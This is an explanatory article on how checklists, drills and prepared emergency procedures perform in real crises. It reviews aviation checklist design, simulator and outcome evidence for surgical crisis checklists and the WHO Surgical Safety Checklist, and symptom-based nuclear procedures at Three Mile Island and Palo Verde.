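# What checklists, drills and prepared procedures achieve in real crises

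## What checklists, drills and plans are, and how their effect is measured

Pilots, surgeons, reactor operators and military staffs decide part of their response to a crisis before it happens. They write down the steps and rehearse them, and sometimes they agree in advance who may act and on what sign. Their tools include checklists, emergency procedures, drills and contingency plans. They prepare this way because they will have little time to think during the crisis. The drawback is that they have to guess what the crisis will look like, and the guess can be wrong.

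### The tools

A checklist is a short written list of steps that someone reads out or ticks off so that none is forgotten. A crew can use it in two ways. In read-and-do, one person reads each step and the crew carries it out before moving to the next. In do-then-confirm, the crew does the whole job from memory, then reads the list to catch anything it missed. *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener's field study of airline crews, describes a weakness in each. Read-and-do has no second check, so if a radio call interrupts the sequence, a skipped step can go unnoticed. Do-then-confirm has a second check but relies on memory for the first pass. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights and found that crews with a long do-then-confirm list tended to use it as read-and-do to save time, and so lost the second check. Hospitals use the same two methods. *Clinical use of an emergency manual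 by resuscitation teams* (Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues, 2023) adds "sampling", which means looking up a single fact such as a drug dose.

An emergency procedure is a set of written instructions for what a crew does once something has gone wrong. It usually branches, so a crew might open one valve if a certain light is on and another if it is off. In aviation, procedures and checklists overlap, because airlines print their emergency procedures in checklist form and call them emergency checklists. Aircraft makers also disagree on what counts as an emergency. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) cites one aircraft built outside the United States that carried 39 sets of emergency procedures, most of which American makers would have classed as abnormal rather than emergency procedures.

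A crew has to choose the right emergency procedure before following it. An event-based procedure requires the crew to identify the cause of the trouble first, while a symptom-based procedure goes by what the instruments show, whatever the cause. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, advised airlines in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) to file emergency procedures under the condition that triggers them, such as smoke in the flight deck, rather than the system that may have caused it, such as the electrics. Pilots can see smoke before they know what caused it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2006) includes among typical mistakes completing the wrong checklist and failing to confirm from the symptoms that a checklist fits.

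A memory item is an emergency step too urgent to wait for the written procedure, so the crew does it from memory and then reads the procedure to confirm it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority preferred four or fewer in any one procedure because stress can impair recall, but it withdrew the whole guidance in November 2026. The FAA prefers none or, where they are necessary, fewer than three, with no decisions in them. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a brief from an aviation-safety vendor, puts the usual number at one to three and describes a strong downward trend.

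A drill is practice of a prepared response, in a simulator or on site, though British aviation documents also use the word for the written procedure. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through an invented crisis without carrying out any actions. A contingency plan covers a whole organisation and is used if a specified event happens. A hospital's plan for a power failure might give the order in which wards close and name the person who calls the generator company.

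A trigger is an observable condition, set in advance, at which someone takes a set action. For example, a town might evacuate when the river reaches a mark painted on a bridge. The official watching the river also needs a decision right, which is the authority to take a given action without asking anyone else. The mark does little good if the official must first get permission to order the evacuation.

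### Routine checklists and crisis checklists

A crash turned the checklist from a scattered habit into a norm in aviation. On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, the four-engined prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, pitched up, stalled at about 300 feet and crashed. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, the investigating board concluded that a built-in lock had still held the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, and that a pilot would probably not have noticed until too late. The board could not rule out a faulty lock, but Samuel's *30 Oct 1935* reproduces the recollection of the co-pilot, Donald Putt, that neither pilot had released it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) says Air Corps staff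 then wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing; *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* credits Boeing instead. A British squadron already had something close to a modern checklist for the Bristol Fighter in 1918, though the Royal Air Force still expected its pilots to learn their checks by heart as late as 1937.

The lists that followed the crash were routine checklists, which people use every time, while nothing is wrong, to prevent trouble. A routine checklist would not have helped Hill once the nose was rising. Tower said that he tried to release the lock at that point but could not reach it. A crisis checklist guides the response after trouble has begun. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crisis checklists in aviation grew mostly out of military flying around the Second World War, when the aim was to reduce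 crashes that followed system failures.

People fail at routine and emergency checklists for different reasons. Crews run routine checklists on every flight, so the danger is boredom and interruption. In Detroit in 1987 and Dallas in 1988, airline crews tried to take off without extending the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed, and both aircraft crashed. A completed pre-takeoff checklist would have prevented either accident. In an emergency, the crew is rarely complacent but may be tired, overloaded and frightened, and it has to find a page that it may never have used outside training.

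The evidence for routine and crisis checklists also differs, and readers often apply findings about the first to the second. Dryver and colleagues describe substantial international evidence that the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, a routine list for operating theatres, reduces deaths and complications. They describe the evidence from actual care as limited for emergency manuals, which are collections of crisis checklists. *Crisis checklists for in-hospital emergencies* introduces its subject by way of the surgical checklist and the lower mortality associated with it. The passage is accurate and places the surgical checklist among routine procedures, but it could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that crisis checklists have been proven to reduce deaths. Aviation research can be misread in the same way, because Degani and Wiener's field study covered only normal checklists,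 not abnormal or emergency ones.

Crisis tools exist because memory and attention get worse when people need them most. A meta-analysis (a pooling of many experiments) by Grant Shields and colleagues found, as Dang (2017) summarises it in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, that acute stress impairs working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind and use them, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking. Dang disputed how the team had sorted its tests of inhibition. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the sorting and the resulting finding that stress makes people worse at attending selectively but better at holding back an automatic reaction. Xin, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Exposure to the Cold Pressor Stress Impairs Working Memory Functions*, call earlier results on working memory equivocal. Their own experiment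 had 24 volunteers and used cold water to cause stress, which is very different from an emergency such as a cabin fire. A written procedure reduces how much people have to remember, but Burian, Dismukes and Barshi (2003), in *The Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project*, a NASA research programme, point out that carrying out an emergency procedure itself depends on thinking that is fragile under stress, workload and time pressure. The crew still has to find the page, read it and judge whether it fits the situation. If stress also makes people less flexible, judging the fit may suffer most, though none of these laboratory studies tested that.

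### How researchers measure the effect

The evidence on crisis tools forms a ladder with three rungs, and most of it sits on the lower two.

The most basic measure is adherence, the share of prescribed steps that a team carries out, compared with and without the tool. In a randomised trial by Dryver and colleagues, resuscitation teams handled eight simulated medical emergencies during their shifts. The median team performed 86% of the key interventions with checklists and 39% without. According to the same paper, checklists cut the share of missed lifesaving steps from 23% to 6% in simulated operating-room crises. These differences are large, but adherence measures only whether people did what was on the list, and it rises just the same if the list is a poor one for the patient.

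The next level of evidence is performance in a simulator, meaning whether the team recognises what is wrong and gets the patient or the aircraft back under control. In another study that Dryver and colleagues summarise, checklists raised adherence to critical steps from 56% to 82%, and the teams also recognised the diagnosis and stabilised the patient's circulation more often. The latter two results are better evidence than adherence, because a correct diagnosis is valuable regardless of which checklist the team used. They are still limited because the people running the scenario decide when a simulated patient recovers.

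The strongest measure is outcomes in real events, but there is very little such evidence for crisis checklists. The closest in Dryver and colleagues' review comes from interviews with anaesthetists about crises in 69 patients. Teams that used an emergency manual caught and corrected omissions in 59% of cases. Where teams had not used one, the anaesthetists reported omissions or delays of their own in 56%. These figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and the teams that used the manual may have been better organised to begin with.

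Real crises are too rare and varied for the strongest kind of evidence to accumulate quickly. Most evidence therefore comes from simulators, accident reports and before-and-after comparisons, each of which has its own flaws.

Simulations mostly overstate how much a checklist would help in a real emergency. Participants know that an emergency is coming and that nobody will die of it. A more serious problem is that the people who write the scenario usually know which checklist they want to test, so the emergency tends to be one that the checklist covers. It can also be unclear what produced the gain. Dryver and colleagues cite a simulation in which teams with access to checklists did not use them systematically, and completed every critical action only when one member was assigned to read the steps aloud, so some of the gain came from having a reader.

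Accident reports have the opposite fault, since investigators mostly study what went wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a review of 37 major accidents at US airlines between 1978 and 1990 that involved the flight crew. In six of the eight takeoff accidents, the crew had failed to carry out checklist procedures properly while taxiing. We can't tell from this how dangerous the lapse is without knowing how many flights with the same lapse landed safely. Degani and Wiener saw pilots on ordinary flights recite the list from memory in a dark cockpit, or call out several items in one go, and the flights continued. The missing cases matter even more for emergency checklists, because a crew whose checklist fitted and worked will often land without a full investigation. Reports that pilots file voluntarily fill some of the gap, but Degani and Wiener warn that these are also biased, because the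 pilots choose what to report.

A before-and-after comparison picks up everything that changed along with the tool. *Impact of Checklist Implementation on Endotracheal Intubation‐Related Complications in Critically Ill Adults*, a study of breathing-tube placement in intensive care, shows two ways this can happen. The hospital also used its new checklist in team training and airway simulations, so the training could account for some of any improvement. And the researchers excluded patients from the checklist period if staff had not used the checklist, whatever the reason. If staff often skipped it for lack of time, the exclusion removed some of the most desperate cases from the "after" group while similar cases stayed in the "before" group.

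Dryver and colleagues designed a study of checklists in real emergencies, set in a resuscitation room in Lund, Sweden, that receives about 4,000 top-priority patients a year. The team first treats the patient unaided. A nurse then reads out the relevant checklist and records each further action the team takes because of it. For 50 patients, three specialists grade each action as indicated, neutral or not indicated, without knowing which ones came from the checklist. The last category matters because a checklist may prompt needless scans and treatments, which would look like successes in a count of completed steps. The statistical bar is low, since with some 75 added actions the study could show only that more than a tenth were indicated, if the true share is about a fifth. The researchers say the design cannot establish an effect on patients' outcomes. They chose do-then-confirm because it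 makes the checklist's contribution easy to count, but concede that read-and-do or sampling may suit an actual crisis better.

Studies can test whether preparation helps when the event matches the script, or what it does in an off-script event, one that departs from the conditions the procedure or plan assumed. A study that answers one question may not answer the other. In an off-script event, preparation might still help by taking care of the familiar part of the problem, it might do nothing, or it might mislead a crew that keeps following steps that no longer fit. One airline's manual, quoted in PRISM, states that no set of procedures covers every combination of failures, and that in the remaining cases "the crew's best judgment and experience should prevail". This works only if the crew notices that the procedures don't cover its situation. Burian and colleagues meant to investigate, among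 other things, the "blind faith" that crews place in checklists, which a simulator scenario written to fit the checklist cannot reveal.

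## Checklists and forgotten steps in surgery

### How a crisis checklist works

Occasionally during an operation, a patient's heart stops, an air bubble enters the bloodstream, or a drug sets off a severe allergic reaction. Such crises happen fairly often in a large hospital, but Alidina, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues point out in *Factors associated with the use of cognitive aids in operating room crises* that a single clinician may go many years without one.

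In a surgical crisis, most people in the room would recognise the right steps if they saw them written down. But there may be ten steps and only minutes to do them, and each is easy to leave out because everyone is busy with the others. Some anaesthetists treating a cardiac arrest did not realise they had left the anaesthetic on until they opened the emergency manual.

A crisis checklist puts the steps on a card so that the team doesn't have to rely on memory, and one person has the job of reading it. Stanford teaches its anaesthesia residents this "reader" role. The reader works down the card and confirms with the team leader that someone has done each step, which leaves the leader free to think about the patient. The card also lists details that people know only vaguely, such as drug doses. Hoffman, in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, describes a simulated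 case of a dangerously slow heartbeat. A team without a checklist remembered to pace the heart electrically but chose too weak a setting, and effective pacing came more than ten minutes late.

### What the simulator trials found

The best-known test is the *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, which Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013. They recruited 17 operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals and put them through 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and a failed airway. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with checklists available and the other half from memory. Three physicians scored whether the teams carried out the critical steps. Teams missed 6% of those steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

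Each team worked both with and without the checklists, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the gap. Because teams might have improved with practice, the researchers adjusted for learning and fatigue as well as for hospital and scenario. After these adjustments, the risk of missing a step with the checklists was 0.28 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team did better with the checklists. An earlier pilot with two teams found a similar difference, with 4% of steps missed with the checklists and 24% without them.

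The trial provides weaker evidence about real operations. Hoffman reports that few surgeons or surgical residents volunteered, so the researchers used mock surgeons. The researchers wrote both the checklists and the list of critical steps they scored, which makes some improvement almost inevitable. Arriaga's group acknowledged that doing well in a simulator does not guarantee good outcomes for patients, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklists for Surgical Crises* (2013).

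The difference between missing 23% of steps and missing 6% looks bigger if we count whole crises instead of single steps. Suppose a crisis has ten critical steps and the team misses each one independently of the others. Working from memory, the team completes any given step 77% of the time, so its chance of completing all ten is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. With the checklist, the chance is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

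But real omissions are not independent, because a team that misreads the crisis will miss several steps together, and some teams are better than others. Suppose that, working from memory, half the teams miss 6% of steps and the other half miss 40%. The average is still 23%, but about 27% of crises would pass without an omission, rather than 7%. The ten-step calculation illustrates how small lapses compound, but it is not an estimate of what happened in Boston.

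In a trial in Swedish emergency departments, checklists more than doubled the share of key interventions that teams carried out, and they seem to have helped most with the later steps. *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that physicians ordered the standard first treatment in 73 of the 76 simulations, with or without a checklist. Teams more often missed the less familiar treatments for a patient who doesn't respond to the first. Twelve of the 38 simulations without a checklist ended because the team could think of nothing else to do, compared with four of the 38 with one.

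Teams in the Swedish trial also didn't have to do what may be the hardest part of a real crisis, which is working out what is wrong. The researchers told every team that the diagnosis would be obvious, and the investigator put the matching checklist on the screen. The Boston trial was a little more demanding, because its scenarios included an unexplained drop in blood pressure. Its cards included ones for low blood pressure and low oxygen, which have many possible causes, so a team could start on those cards before it knew what was wrong. Atul Gawande, the Boston trial's senior author, said in a press release from AHRQ (2013), the US health-research agency that funded the work, that the results disproved surgeons' old belief that crises are too complex for simple checklists. That is fair for the crises on the cards, but the trial did not test any others.

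A crisis checklist may not improve performance even when it fits the emergency. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised simulation trial in primary care, found no improvement. The researchers suspect that a checklist adds little when the response is already well rehearsed, or when it depends on recognising the condition, as starting chest compressions does. Some teams couldn't work their own equipment and struggled to connect an oxygen mask and open the flow, which no checklist would have fixed.

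Teams with crisis aids don't always miss as few as 6% of critical steps. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle Designs*, 27 anaesthesia teams worked through simulated emergencies with two sets of aids, one branching and one a plain sequence of steps. They missed a median of 27% of critical steps with the branching set and 29% with the plain one. The researchers scored different steps from those in Boston, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

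### How often teams open them in real operations

Nobody has shown in real operations that crisis checklists save lives. A more basic problem is that clinicians often don't open them.

Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, surveyed the anaesthesia department at the University of Chicago before and after it introduced a set of crisis cards. The department put laminated cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine, marked the drawer with a red-bordered sticker, and gave lectures on why memory fails under pressure. Clinicians recalled using an aid in 12 of 180 critical events before the programme and 15 of 155 afterwards. The programme made the cards easier to find, and the number of people who gave "not available" as their reason for not using an aid fell from 50 to 17. But the most common reason,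 that they didn't need one, hardly changed, with 60 clinicians giving it before and 57 after.

Some of them were surely right. Many of the events were episodes of low blood pressure or low oxygen, which anaesthetists treat routinely and for which the Chicago set had no card. Others said the same about massive bleeding and cardiac arrest, but the simulator results give reason to doubt them, because people who forget a step don't usually know they have. Clinicians who resist crisis checklists are also often afraid of looking incompetent.

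Other hospitals report much higher use. In the interviews with anaesthetists about crises in 69 patients, teams had opened the emergency manual in 37. The manual may have been a distraction in 8% of the crises, though no one thought it had harmed the patient. Of the 32 crises in which teams did not open the manual, the anaesthetists judged that 31% ended too quickly for it to help, and that in another 13% the team had done every key action without it.

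Chicago's figure of under a tenth is lower than this one of over a half partly because the studies counted different events. The interviewers picked crises to which the manual applied, while the Chicago survey included every critical event that people remembered. The interviews also took place at two academic hospitals with a history of training staff to use the manual, whereas the Chicago programme was brief. In *Best Location and Reader Role in Usage of Emergency Manuals*, a survey of experienced users in China, 90% reported using a manual in a critical event in the past year, which is unsurprising for that group. All these figures depend on memory, and clinicians probably remember using the manual better than they remember not using it.

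### The routine surgical checklist

There is far more evidence on outcomes for the World Health Organization's routine Surgical Safety Checklist, which has 19 items split across three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, the nurse and anaesthetist confirm out loud the patient's identity, allergies, airway and risk of heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, the whole team introduces itself by name and role, confirms the patient and the procedure, talks through what could go wrong, and checks that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, the nurse confirms that the team has accounted for every sponge, needle and instrument.

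Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before it was introduced and 3,955 after. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

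A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry decided to publish each hospital's compliance with the checklist. All of the hospitals studied had adopted one between June 2008 and September 2010. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used administrative health data on more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals to compare three months before adoption with three months after. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be chance, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. No hospital's death rate changed significantly. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. Among children in the province, complications were 4.08% before and 4.12% after.

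Urbach's group noted that no randomised trial had yet shown that the checklist works. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported one from Norway. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals switched to the checklist one after another over ten months. Comparing them with the specialties still waiting helped separate the checklist's effect from changes that were happening anyway, which a simple before-and-after study cannot do. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant.

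| Study | Design | Operations without / with checklist | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals in eight countries | 3,733 / 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals in Ontario | 109,341 / 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Randomised stepped wedge, five specialties in two Norwegian hospitals | 2,212 / 2,263 | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |

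Pooled results favour the checklist but are not conclusive. Urbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of three before-and-after studies that found relative risks of 0.57 for death and 0.63 for complications. Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, pooled 11 studies with 453,292 patients and found smaller effects, with odds ratios of 0.75 for death and 0.73 for complications, though results varied widely between studies. Oddly, in their own new cohort of 44,814 patients in 27 countries, patients whose teams used a checklist had about half the odds of dying but no fewer complications. The researchers warned that hospitals where checklists are routine may simply give better care.

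There is also less research on this one checklist than the number of reviews suggests. *Safety of surgery*, a quality assessment based on a search in May 2023, started with 28 articles and ended with three meta-analyses. Four others reached the final round but had studied different checklists. Dryver's group calls the evidence on the WHO checklist robust, which is reasonable for complications outside Ontario but too strong for deaths, since the one randomised trial here was inconclusive and the largest study found no clear effect.

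### Why the studies disagree

Weak study design might explain why the early effects were so big, but it doesn't explain why the Ontario study found almost no effect. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group. They kept the study under a year to leave less time for other improvements, and they found that having a researcher in the operating room made no difference to the drop in complications, though staff who know their hospital is in a study may still try harder. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, and because surgical outcomes tend to improve with time, that design should have made the checklist look more effective there too. The Norwegian trial had the strongest design of the three, and it found a large drop in complications.

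The choice of hospitals probably matters more. Each of the eight hospitals in the WHO study had a local investigator leading the project, a supportive administration and feedback on where its care was falling short. The Ontario study included nearly every hospital in the province, whether or not its staff were keen on the checklist. Urbach's group points out that hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish. With thousands of hospitals adopting the checklist, some will improve by luck.

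Low baseline risk is another possible explanation. Patients in rich countries rarely die from surgery, so there are fewer deaths to prevent. In the WHO study, death rates fell from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four high-income hospitals, which could be due to chance, and from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four poorer ones. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) write in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* that acceptance remains limited in developing countries, which may have the most to gain. Ontario's patients were at low risk even by rich-country standards. About 61% had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations.

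This explanation is incomplete. Ontario's emergency patients were not at low risk, yet their death rate fell only from 4.51% to 4.12%, a relative drop of about 9%, much the same as for other patients. If low risk had been hiding a strong effect, that effect should have appeared in the emergency group. In Norway, which is also rich, complications fell by two-fifths.

Ontario's null result rules out the halving of deaths in the WHO study, but not a modest benefit. The range of uncertainty runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it came to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

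The checklist's effect may also depend on how well hospitals put it into practice. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects either added extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists, from before the operation to discharge. Training may therefore explain part of those effects. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), a second analysis of the Norwegian trial, examined how checklist use affected care and patient outcomes. When teams used all three parts, the share of patients who got antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. These results support the idea that good use matters, though teams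 that complete every part may be more careful in other ways.

The WHO study's figures for individual hospitals only partly support the idea that checklists work by preventing forgotten steps. The researchers tracked six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as the idea would predict. But at a hospital in a rich country, staff did all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, helped, or perhaps the hospital was improving anyway.

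### Ticked boxes

A hospital can report near-perfect use of the checklist while its teams skip most of it. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% in every later period. These figures typically came from a coordinator at the hospital, often a nurse, who judged whether the team had completed it. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted such figures, and The Hospitalist reported his view under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

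For *Implementing a surgical checklist*, a 2012 paper that Urbach's group cites, Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist. No team completed all 13 checks in that part, and on average teams did four.

Colorado hospitals had reported that using the checklist was standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, sent trained observers to ten of them and collected 854 observations. Only 71% of their reports described physicians taking an active part, and in 9% most of the room was not paying attention. Teams were consistently poor at discussing expected blood loss, the length of the operation and the anaesthetist's concerns. Unlike confirming a name, which a surgeon can do by reflex, these items require thinking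 about the particular patient.

Researchers who counted checklist use themselves also found low rates. Melekie and Getahun (2015), in *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, found that staff at a university hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, used the checklist in 112 of 282 operations (39.7%). At a hospital in the Netherlands where the checklist was mandatory, staff fully completed it in 39% of operations. More than a decade after the WHO study, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, still described its use as often low in frequency and quality.

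If Ontario's teams were mostly ticking boxes, then Urbach and colleagues measured the effect of a paperwork rule, and the checks themselves might still work. The Dutch hospital's results appear to support this strongly, but they can't show how much the checks helped. After the hospital introduced the checklist, patients whose teams completed it had 0.23 times the odds of dying, compared with patients before. Patients whose teams partly completed it did no better than before, and those whose teams skipped it had 1.57 times the earlier odds. The missing checklist can't explain that increase, because the earlier patients had no checklist either. More likely, teams skipped it for the sickest patients, in the most hurried operations. That would have left healthier patients in the group with completed checklists, which would explain some of that group's lower odds of dying.

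## Emergency procedures in nuclear control rooms

Unlike the teams in most of the surgical simulations, a reactor crew often can't quickly tell which crisis it faces. The operators work out the reactor's condition from instruments in a separate control room, and several faults can produce the same first signs. Even a good emergency procedure is of little use if the crew can't tell that it applies, and nuclear engineers have rebuilt their procedures around that problem.

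### Three Mile Island

The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. Pumps drive water through the hot core and then through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the water in the core loop under high pressure so that it doesn't boil, and operators use the water level in the tank to judge how full the loop is. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the core must stay covered with water.

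On 28 March 1979, the water supply to the steam generators at Three Mile Island failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve on the pressuriser opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling loop lost water through it for more than two hours. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The pressure fell, as it does in any leak, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators concluded that the loop was too full and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The water fell below the top of the core, and much of the fuel melted.

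The Three Mile Island plant had an emergency procedure for loss of coolant, but it was event-based, so the operators had to recognise a loss of coolant before they had a reason to follow it. They thought there was too much coolant. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, studied the first 150 minutes of the accident for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They found that it was unclear which procedures applied to which situations and that the operators had no systematic method of diagnosis. They also found the procedures "grossly deficient" in helping the operators to spot the failed relief valve or decide when to override the emergency pumps.

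The accident is weaker evidence against event-based procedures than it may seem, because so much else was wrong. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the control room's vertical panels. Simulator practice took up only 5% of training time, although the training programme met every government standard. The loss-of-coolant procedure had serious faults in content and layout, so choosing it might not have been enough. Malone and colleagues blamed the equipment, information on display, procedures and training rather than the operators.

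According to *Training recommendations for ERG-based emergency operating procedures*, a Westinghouse conference paper, event-based procedures were also wordy and hard to follow, and the operator in charge might not open them until the plant was stable. Edward Frederick, one of the operators on duty at Three Mile Island, later said that engineers should analyse every situation before an operator has to face it. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, quotes him to illustrate the thinking behind the industry's rewritten procedures.

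Rewriting the emergency procedures was slow. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the agency required every plant in December 1982 to submit material for upgrading its procedures, and began auditing the results in 1984. The NRC's *Deficiencies in Upgrade Programs for Plant Emergency Operating Procedures* (1987) warned that many utilities were still developing and introducing the new procedures inadequately.

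### How a symptom-based procedure works

The new procedures were symptom-based. Westinghouse's group of plant owners, which maintains the emergency procedures for most pressurised-water reactors, defines "diagnosis" as the process that directs operators to the right guidance for the current state of the plant. Operators can therefore make a diagnosis without identifying the cause of the emergency.

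When a steam-generator tube breaks, radioactive water from the core loop leaks into the steam side of the plant, which has valves that open to the air. The crew has to find the damaged steam generator, seal it off and bring down the pressure that is driving the leak.

After an emergency reactor shutdown, the crew opens a procedure called E-0, whatever caused the shutdown. One operator reads the steps aloud from a page with two columns. The left column gives the action and the expected reading, and the right column gives the action to take if the reading is different.

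The crew then works through a series of instrument checks. At step 4 it decides whether the plant needs safety injection, the emergency pumping of water into the core loop. At step 9 it checks whether to close the main steam lines. At step 19 it checks for a broken tube by looking for radiation in water samples from the steam generators, the air drawn out of the condenser, and the steam lines.

If the crew finds radiation, it switches to E-3, the procedure for a tube rupture. The third step of E-3 has eight parts for sealing off the damaged steam generator, and some of them require a worker outside the control room.

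Meanwhile another member of the crew, usually an engineer known as the shift technical advisor, monitors the critical safety functions, the conditions that keep the fuel and its barriers intact. The Westinghouse procedures rank them. Stopping the chain reaction comes first, followed by cooling the core, having somewhere for the heat to go, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of water in the loop. The advisor checks each one on a short branching chart that ends in a colour. If it is red or orange, the crew interrupts its work, follows a procedure for restoring that function, and then resumes where it left off.

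E-3 is still a procedure for one named event, so using it still depends on a diagnosis. The engineers who wrote E-0 did that reasoning in advance and turned it into questions about instruments. If the questions don't identify the event, the crew can fall back on the ranked functions, because they can keep the core cool without knowing why it was getting hot.

Emergency procedures work well when the event matches the one they were written for. In a simulator study at Halden in Norway, which the NRC reported in 2009, 14 Swedish crews dealt with an ordinary steam generator tube rupture. All 14 transferred from step 19 of E-0, the initial diagnostic procedure, to E-3, the tube rupture procedure, about seven minutes after opening E-0 on average. The median crew sealed off the damaged steam generator 15 minutes after the leak began, and only one crew took longer than the 20 minutes allowed.

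### Palo Verde

At 4:34 a.m. on 14 March 1993, a steam-generator tube broke at Unit 2 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, with the reactor at almost full power. The NRC (1994) put the leak at about 240 gallons (908 litres) a minute. A radiation monitor on the steam line sounded, and the operators saw pressure and water level falling. Several suspected a broken tube within minutes. But the plant had also been having trouble with its turbine controls, a relief valve was already leaking, and the crew had started up gas-removal equipment that night that might have been leaking too.

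The operators shut the reactor down at 4:47, and soon afterwards the radiation alarm stopped. The NRC (1993) inspection team thought that the monitor had probably been detecting a form of nitrogen that is produced only while the reactor is running. After the shutdown, an automatic safety signal closed the pipes that carried water to a second set of monitors. A third monitor, on the condenser exhaust, had an electronic fault. Even in working order it would not have sounded for about 20 minutes, because the plant had based its alarm setting on the radiation dose at the site boundary, and that setting was much higher than the level at which a broken tube becomes dangerous to ignore.

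No monitor was in alarm when the crew reached the diagnostic chart. One branch of the chart depended on whether certain radiation alarms were sounding. The operators had learned to answer only for that moment, which the inspectors called the "snapshot" approach, so an alarm that had sounded a few minutes earlier didn't count. The chart led them to the procedure for an ordinary shutdown, but the water level was too low for that procedure to apply. They went through the chart again and got the same result.

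The crew then opened the functional recovery procedure, which is meant for events that nobody can diagnose and protects the safety functions whatever the cause. One step reopened the pipes to the second set of monitors, and a later step had the crew check again for a broken tube. They reached that check a few minutes before the alarms began to return at 5:29. The operators knew what the alarms meant, but the plant's rules did not let them repeat the check or start a new diagnosis until they had finished the procedure. They formally identified the rupture at 6:40 and sealed off the steam generator at 7:28, almost three hours after the tube broke. Managers had judged the plant stable and let the crews change shifts first, which added to the delay.

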